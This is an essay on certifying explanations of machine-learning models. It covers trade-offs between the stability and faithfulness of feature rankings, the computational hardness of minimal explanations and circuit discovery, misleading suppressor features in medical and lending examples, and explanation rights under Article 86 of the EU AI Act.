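No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say x1. If it is also stable, it puts x1 first for the model x1 + 2·x2 as well, but that model scores x2 higher, so the ranking is not faithful. If the ranking puts x2 first instead, it is not faithful to the other model, which scores x1 higher.

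Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring the ranking to reproduce every difference between the scores. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability contradict each other even if the ranking can report ties. Their proposed solution needs the weaker definition.

The paper includes a Lean-checked proof of the theorem, whose core assumes only that two equally good models disagree. The Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but not that a given dataset meets it. The paper also describes the order of two correlated features as a coin flip, but this holds only if the features are interchangeable as well as correlated. For example, if the true relationship is 2·x1 + x2, a linear fit with enough data will rank x1 first every time unless the correlation is perfect.

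The quantitative results need more assumptions, which fit less well. For boosted decision trees, the paper's basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature appears in 5.3 times as many splits as its partner. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Disagreement is still common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Disagreement may matter less at the top of the rankings, where Spieker and colleagues found that equally accurate models seldom disagreed.

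One way out is to give up stability and explain a single model. This suits a lender, because the applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. Another is to give up completeness and report ties. The user trains M models from different random seeds, averages their scores, and declares a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its variation between models. If the difference averages Δ with standard deviation σ, the averaged order is correct with 95% probability when

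M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

Three models are enough if Δ equals σ. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was about 0.15σ, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, the order still flipped about 30% of the time, so it would have been better to report a tie. The averaged ranking describes the training procedure, but the deployed model's own ranking may differ.

Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable but no less arbitrary. Merging the two features into one removes the conflict but hides their separate roles. Counterfactuals also differ between models. Some methods avoid this by requiring several models to approve the applicant, but the applicant must then make a larger change.

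### A stable map or the true gradient

A similar conflict arises within one model as the input moves. Suppose the gradient at x and the gradient at a nearby point y are a distance G apart. For any attribution map, the triangle inequality gives

(error at x) + (change in the map from x to y) + (error at y) ≥ G,

where the error is the distance between the map and the gradient. In the two-feature network, swapping the values 0.80 and 0.78 turns the gradient from (1, 0) into (0, 1), so G is 1.41. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input trades one kind of failure for the other.

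| Noise σ | Error at each point | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

In every row, the two errors and the change add up to exactly 1.41. No other method could reduce the change between these points without increasing the total error.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) measures both quantities over many inputs. It adds smoothness (similar scores for similar features) and low complexity (few or small scores), and notes that no explanation can be the best on all four measures unless the model is linear. Its method lets the user set a weight for each property and computes the map with the lowest weighted total, which at least makes the compromise explicit. The right weights depend on the task. The paper cites a study in which people audited models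 better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with robust ones.

The inequality applies only to faithfulness to the gradient. Yeh and colleagues measured faithfulness by infidelity and found that moderate smoothing made their maps both more faithful and more stable. By that measure, stability trades off against faithfulness only when smoothing goes beyond a moderate amount.

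*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* takes the more optimistic view that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. Moderate smoothing fits that view, but a constant map does not, because it is perfectly robust without being faithful.

Changing the model can remove the conflict, as the training penalty of Wicker and colleagues does, but it sometimes greatly reduces accuracy. Training the model to resist attacks on its predictions is less reliable. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), this often makes image features easier for people to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

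### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

For a ReLU network, deciding whether any input in a box gets a different label is NP-complete, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but no algorithm can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode logic problems. When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 0 if c is 1 and both a and b are 0, and otherwise equals 1. It therefore represents the condition "a or b or not c". A network can add up thousands of such conditions and penalize inputs between 0 and 1. To find out whether the sum can equal the number of conditions, one must then determine whether any input satisfies them all.

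Few trained networks resemble such puzzles. Verifiers settle many queries on trained networks by branch and bound. The share of queries that time out is a better guide to how hard a particular network is to verify than the theorem is.

Finding a minimal sufficient set takes one verifier query per feature. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder, because it requires searching for a set that works for all values of the remaining features. This puts the problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Under standard assumptions, a number of queries polynomial in the number of features is not always enough.

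Additive models avoid this hardness because their features do not interact. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again when each component of the model may combine even a small, fixed number of features.

The paper recovers an efficient method by requiring a stronger kind of sufficiency. Suppose x1 and x3 are fixed, and x2 feeds two components whose outputs are added. The components give −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so {x1, x3} is sufficient for a positive label. In the stronger test, x2 can take a different value in each component, so the total can be −4 and {x1, x3} fails. Any set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, and the number of rounds of queries grows only linearly, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

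Allowing exceptions does not make the search easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes this to a loss of monotonicity, meaning that fixing another feature can make the label less certain. For example, suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" 20% of the time, and the label is positive when they agree. For an input where both are "yes", the chance of a positive label is 68% with neither feature fixed, 20% with one fixed, and 100% with both fixed. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that the label stays the same rises from about 56% to 68% to 100%.

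| Features fixed | Input with both "yes" | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68% | 56% |
| one | 20% | 68% |
| both | 100% | 100% |

If a probability of 60% is enough, the input in the middle column needs no features. But an algorithm that starts with both features and tries to drop them one at a time stops immediately, because dropping just one lowers the probability to 20%. Finding a minimal set of this kind for one input is NP-hard even for decision trees. For neural networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest, unless P equals NP.

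The average in the last column never falls when another feature is fixed. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that dropping features one at a time does find a minimal set for a whole dataset in polynomial time, for any model that runs in polynomial time. If the features are also independent, a similar algorithm finds a set within a constant factor of the smallest size for a fixed dataset.

These results, however, identify the features that determine the label on average, not the reasons for one refusal. They are based on counts of recorded cases and prove nothing about a region. For a single decision, checking a given set of features by sampling still takes little compute, and the only hard part is finding the smallest set.

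### Searching for the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, for fully connected networks, it is NP-hard to find a circuit within a given size limit that matches the network's output on even a single input. Checking a candidate circuit takes only one run, but the search remains hard for shallow networks, and several kinds of approximate answer are also intractable to find. Even the 72-filter network that Hadad and colleagues studied has about 5 × 10²¹ possible circuits.

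Quasi-minimal circuits can still be found because the search takes much less computation. An empty circuit fails and the whole network passes, so adding components one at a time in any fixed order must at some point turn a failure into a pass. A binary search finds such a point quickly.

Adolfi and colleagues cite the failures of existing circuit-finding methods as a sign that finding circuits is hard in real networks too. Those failures could have other causes, such as too few examples. Hadad and colleagues found some MNIST circuits that matched a lower bound on size, which suggests that easy cases exist, provided the bound holds for those networks.

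### How many examples prove a model right

Researchers often test a circuit or a replacement network on sample inputs and treat a perfect score as evidence that it is correct on every input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, calculate how many examples it would take to prove this. Their certificate is a set of labelled examples that only the correct function fits, among all the functions that a class of models can compute.

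Allowing rival circuits one extra unit can make such a certificate enormous. This is clearest for threshold circuits, networks whose units output 1 when a weighted sum reaches some limit. Suppose a correct circuit has s units and at least two layers, and its rivals may have s + 1 units. The extra unit can detect one pattern in t of the input bits and force a fixed output whenever that pattern appears. There are 2ᵗ patterns, so there are 2ᵗ rivals, each wrong on a different group of inputs, and each example can rule out at most one of them. With t = 30, the certificate needs over a billion examples. For the simplified transformers in the paper, one extra attention head and six extra numbers per position have the same effect.

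To test whether training produces such rivals, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers at each of three lengths to recognize correct binary additions. They counted only models that passed training and validation checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each.

| Length of the numbers | Models with errors on held-out pairs | Median number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
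| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made an error on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would expose them all, but with random sampling it would take about 3 million examples, or 96% of the held-out test set, to have a 95% chance of doing so. Trained models can therefore behave like the rivals in the proof, although most of the models at every length made no errors on held-out inputs.

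A statistical guarantee is still possible for a model of any size. If the model answers 299 random inputs correctly, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. On 30-bit inputs, that still allows more than 10 million mistakes, which is a serious gap if an attacker chooses the inputs.

The exponential bound applies only to tests that run the network without reading its weights. A proof that reads the weights, like the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, can cover every input without running them all, but it is limited by the difficulty of verification. Neither limit matters for small problems. The 10-bit addition task has about 2 billion possible inputs, few enough to run them all, but a 32-bit version would have about 10²⁹, which is too many.

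## Which guarantees are worth certifying

No explanation can have every desirable property at once, and proving even one can take hours of computation. Anyone certifying explanations therefore has to choose which property to prove, and researchers disagree about which should come first.

### Stability and the constant explanation

We can't check an explanation of a network's decision against a known correct one. Schuster and Boge (2025) conclude in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. If two nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical scores but different explanations, both have grounds to doubt the explanation method.

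Unstable findings are also hard to act on. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes how Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model and found a feature linked to refusing requests. They identified it from chat-formatted text, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. An engineer who adjusted that feature to change when the model refuses could not rely on the same effect outside chats.

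The obvious objection is that a method that returns the same heatmap for every input and every network is perfectly stable. Schuster and Boge therefore pair stability with a demand for distinct explanations. Let z and z′ be two cases, each an input together with its output:

- if z and z′ are less than ε apart, their explanations must differ by less than δ;
- if z and z′ are more than ε′ apart, their explanations must differ by more than δ′.

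A constant explanation passes the first test for every δ and fails the second. The same two conditions can be applied to models, so that similar networks receive similar explanations and different networks different ones. Some existing methods fail the second of these conditions. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison in which several kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights.

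The second condition is too strict for inputs. The model 2·x1 + x2 has the gradient (2, 1) everywhere, which describes it correctly but gives distant inputs identical explanations. Schuster and Boge allow for exceptions by requiring distinct explanations only with high probability, or by naming regions where explanations should agree. For a linear model, the exception would have to cover the whole input space. The condition makes more sense for models, because a map that stays the same when the model changes is a warning sign.

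Bound propagation could already prove both that an explanation is stable and that it differs between networks. For example, suppose one network computes max(x1, x2) − 0.5 and another computes min(x1, x2) − 0.5. When each feature moves by up to 0.005 from (0.80, 0.78), the gradient is always (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. Each gradient map is therefore constant over this range, and the two maps are always 1.41 apart. A method that always returns the same map would fail this paired certificate, which takes about twice the computation of an ordinary stability certificate.

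An explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong. A barcode computed from a network's weights would stay the same for every input and differ between networks, but it would explain nothing. Schuster and Boge acknowledge this problem and also require that several methods with the same goal agree, after each has passed the stability and distinctness tests on its own. Their study is purely conceptual, and nobody has measured how often explanations that pass are correct.

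### Agreement with the model

A different approach compares the explanation with the model instead of with other explanations. This provides a ground truth, because anyone with access to the model can observe its labels. A verifier can often determine, for example, whether certain features are sufficient for the model's label.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* compared verified explanations with those from Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that test sufficiency on sampled inputs instead of proving it. The sampling methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were actually sufficient. A person who relied on the rest would expect the label to hold in cases where it does not.

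A model's confidence can drop sharply even when its label provably stays the same. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) adds a minimum confidence to the definition of a sufficient explanation. In the two-feature network at (0.80, 0.78), requiring a score of at least 0.29 leaves x1 sufficient but rules out x2, which guarantees only 0.28. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that, for graphs and strings, whether sufficient explanations exist depends on the classifier and on which parts an explanation may select.

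There is a stronger case for certifying agreement with the model first than for starting with stability. A true statement about a single input remains true even if it fails for nearby inputs, and stability does not make a false statement any better. But a true statement about the model can still lead readers to a false belief about something else.

### A true explanation that misleads

Suppose a model has to detect a disease from blood pressure and age. Both the disease and age raise blood pressure, but age is unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature like age a suppressor. It helps the model remove irrelevant variation from a feature that predicts the target, though it does not predict the target on its own.

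Let s be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with equal probability. Let n be the effect of age, spread evenly between −2 and 2 and independent of s. The model receives x1 = s + n and x2 = n. The best model is x1 − x2, which equals s and so is always right. Haufe and colleagues use the same construction with the sign of x2 reversed.

Under every certificate discussed so far, age would be part of the explanation. The gradient is (1, −1) at every input, so the gradient map is perfectly stable at any radius and predicts the effect of every input change exactly, which means its infidelity is zero. For a patient with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the only sufficient set contains both features. Raising x2 to 1.5 changes the label, and a healthy patient with those values could exist, so age stays in the explanation even if the proof is restricted to realistic data.

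All of these claims are true of the model, but a doctor who concludes from them that age is a sign of the disease would be wrong.

Agreement between methods does not help either, because the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues report. Methods that do this score well on the usual faithfulness tests, since deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse. The table shows what happens in the example when x2 is deleted and the model must use the sign of x1 alone.

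| Model | Accuracy | Oldest quarter labelled ill | Youngest quarter labelled ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| x1 alone | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Only the model that uses age treats old and young patients alike. If x2 were a protected attribute, a certificate that x2 can never change the label would hold for the unfair model and fail for the fair one. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from the other features.

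One proposed minimum requirement for many uses of explanations is that a feature may receive importance only if it has a statistical association with the target. The Pattern method, which scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output across the data, meets this requirement here. Its scores are proportional to (1, 0), so age gets no importance. These scores depend on the data as well as the model, so a verifier given only the network cannot prove them correct. A statistical guarantee is still possible. With 1,000 patients, an observed correlation near zero would be within about 0.06 of the true value, with 95% confidence.

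Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with a user's question, define what a correct answer would be, and design a method to provide it. Robustness comes last in their six-step process. Ordinary attribution maps can still be right for some purposes when the data contain suppressors. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs should learn that x2 matters, since deleting it would lower accuracy by 25 points. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how often explanations mislead in this way.

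### Interpretation as a test of the model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that explanations, like other scientific claims, should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. According to the paper, falsifiable explanations help engineers repair known faults, reproducible ones help them detect faulty mechanisms behind correct answers, and predictive ones help them anticipate failures that no test has yet revealed.

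A certificate fits the first two standards well, because a single counterexample would refute it and anyone can rerun the proof. But it can leave the most important question open, as in the paper's machine translation example. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender. It chooses the masculine, and one neuron turns out to control the choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men.

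A proof that the neuron is active for every sentence of this kind would be true under both interpretations. To separate them, the perturbation set has to include sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs. The same applies to labels for features and attention heads. Before computing a proof, researchers should write down the most plausible rival explanation and check that the perturbation set contains inputs for which the two explanations make different predictions.

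Successful repairs have not needed proofs so far. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts expert-defined medical concepts from knee X-rays before it grades arthritis, and its performance improved significantly after experts corrected the predicted concepts. In another, strengthening the features related to regular expressions (text-search patterns) improved a language model on tasks that required them. In both cases, the evidence that the repair worked was the improved performance. The paper also lists failures, including interventions that affect several behaviours at once or work on some inputs but not on similar ones.

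### The model as it is or a model trained for proof

When Wicker and colleagues trained networks to be easy to certify, accuracy did not fall on financial data, but it fell 20% on images of blood cells. A lender therefore has little reason to refuse the guarantee, but a clinic would have to accept more wrong diagnoses to get steadier heatmaps. That is hard to justify unless the steadier heatmaps prevent even more errors.

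A simpler model does not guarantee a correct reading either. The model in the blood-pressure example is linear, and its weights are visible. Haufe and colleagues point out that additive models and decision trees have the same problem, because their readers tend to assume that the features are independent. Simple models do shorten the list of features that someone has to investigate.

The choice also depends on who needs the explanation and when. A developer can still change the model, but an auditor or a refused applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, so a certificate for a retrained replacement would not answer their question. A better verifier would help them, even if it handled only the ten or twenty features of a typical scoring model.

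### Debugging, advice and audit

According to Haufe and colleagues, no single explanation can serve every user. A developer may want to know which inputs the model uses, a physician whether it relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a regulator whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reflects this by defining an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. It also calls for adding correctness to the definition.

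For debugging, voting over example sets is worth doing because it takes seconds and makes circuits more consistent. A worst-case proof matters less, since the developer can run the model as often as needed and will test any repair anyway. A verifier's most useful output is often the counterexample, which the developer can add to the test set.

An applicant seeking a loan needs to know that the advice will work, and certificates against model changes address only part of this. Suppose the lender again uses x1 − x2, this time to estimate regular saving, where x1 is the change in the applicant's bank balance over a month and x2 is one-off income such as a bonus. An applicant with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.5 scores −1 and is refused. A counterfactual method could correctly report that lowering x2 to 0.4 would raise the score to 0.1 and change the decision.

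If the applicant gives up that much of the bonus, the balance falls by the same amount, so x1 drops to −0.6 and the score is still −1. The advice fails although the lender has not changed its model. A certificate for every small change in the weights would have missed this failure, because its proof assumes x1 is fixed.

We can fix this by telling the verifier how the features depend on each other. If it treats the bonus as a single input that moves both x1 and x2, it can prove that no change in the bonus alters the decision. But someone has to supply that rule. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that reliable advice generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations, which observational data cannot provide. Some methods work with partial knowledge. A lender could also limit its advice to quantities whose effects it understands, such as regular saving.

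Advice that changes the decision may still leave the applicant no more likely to repay. This concerns the lender more than the applicant, but it matters in medicine, where treating a symptom can change a model's prediction without curing the disease.

Worst-case proofs are most justified in audits, because the company under audit has an interest in the result and may choose the explanation method, the order in which an algorithm drops features, or the reference inputs. A proof over a set that the auditor chose limits this freedom. As the age example shows, a proof about the inputs is not enough. The auditor also needs each group's decision and error rates, which they can estimate from a sample of real cases with a statistical guarantee.

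### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring, except those listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system, called the deployer, must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

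The article mentions neither proof nor stability. A sufficiency certificate could support a statement about the main elements of a decision, but the system's role in the procedure, including whether staff could overrule the score, is a fact about the organization. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

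The right under Article 86 has little practical force yet. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date. But those amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission explained in its slides on the proposal, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that Article 86 has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk.

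Even after that date, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps its current scoring model could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

Under a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, data protection law already requires an organization to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to state how far different data would have led to a different result, but handing over an algorithm is not enough.

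That last suggestion is a counterfactual, which the lender can check by running the model once on the changed data. The duty therefore requires true statements about the model that made the decision, and most lenders could verify these without a formal proof. A proof becomes useful if the lender makes a broader claim, such as that no change in one item would have altered the result. The requirement to explain how the data were used also matters for suppressors. In the blood-pressure example, "we used your age" would be true, but a patient would need to know that "we used your age to adjust your blood-pressure reading."

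### Whether guarantees help people

No published user study seems to have tested explanations that carry a formal guarantee. The nearest evidence is about the form of the explanation. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) compared attribution maps with the output of its method, *UnCLE*, which produces sufficient conditions and counterfactuals expressed as concepts in an image. The study asked people to predict a model's behaviour, and measured how often they made a prediction (coverage) and how often those predictions were right (precision).

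| Form of explanation | Gain in coverage over attributions | Gain in precision over attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient conditions | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| Counterfactuals | 6.8% | 14.2% |

These explanations were based on sampling, so the gains don't measure the value of a proof. The attribution maps also came from a different method, so part of the difference may be due to the method rather than the form of the explanation.

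A guarantee could even do harm, because a label such as "mathematically proved" might make people trust the decision more, although the proof concerns only the explanation. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve people's performance with an AI system, and one in which people accepted the system's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

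To find out, researchers could show one group verified explanations and another group sampled ones, then ask both to predict the model's decision on new cases that keep the named features. A third group could see the verified explanations without being told about the proof, which would separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of knowing they are proven. The additive credit models of Bassan and colleagues would suit this experiment because their verified explanations are short and most of the sampled ones were wrong.
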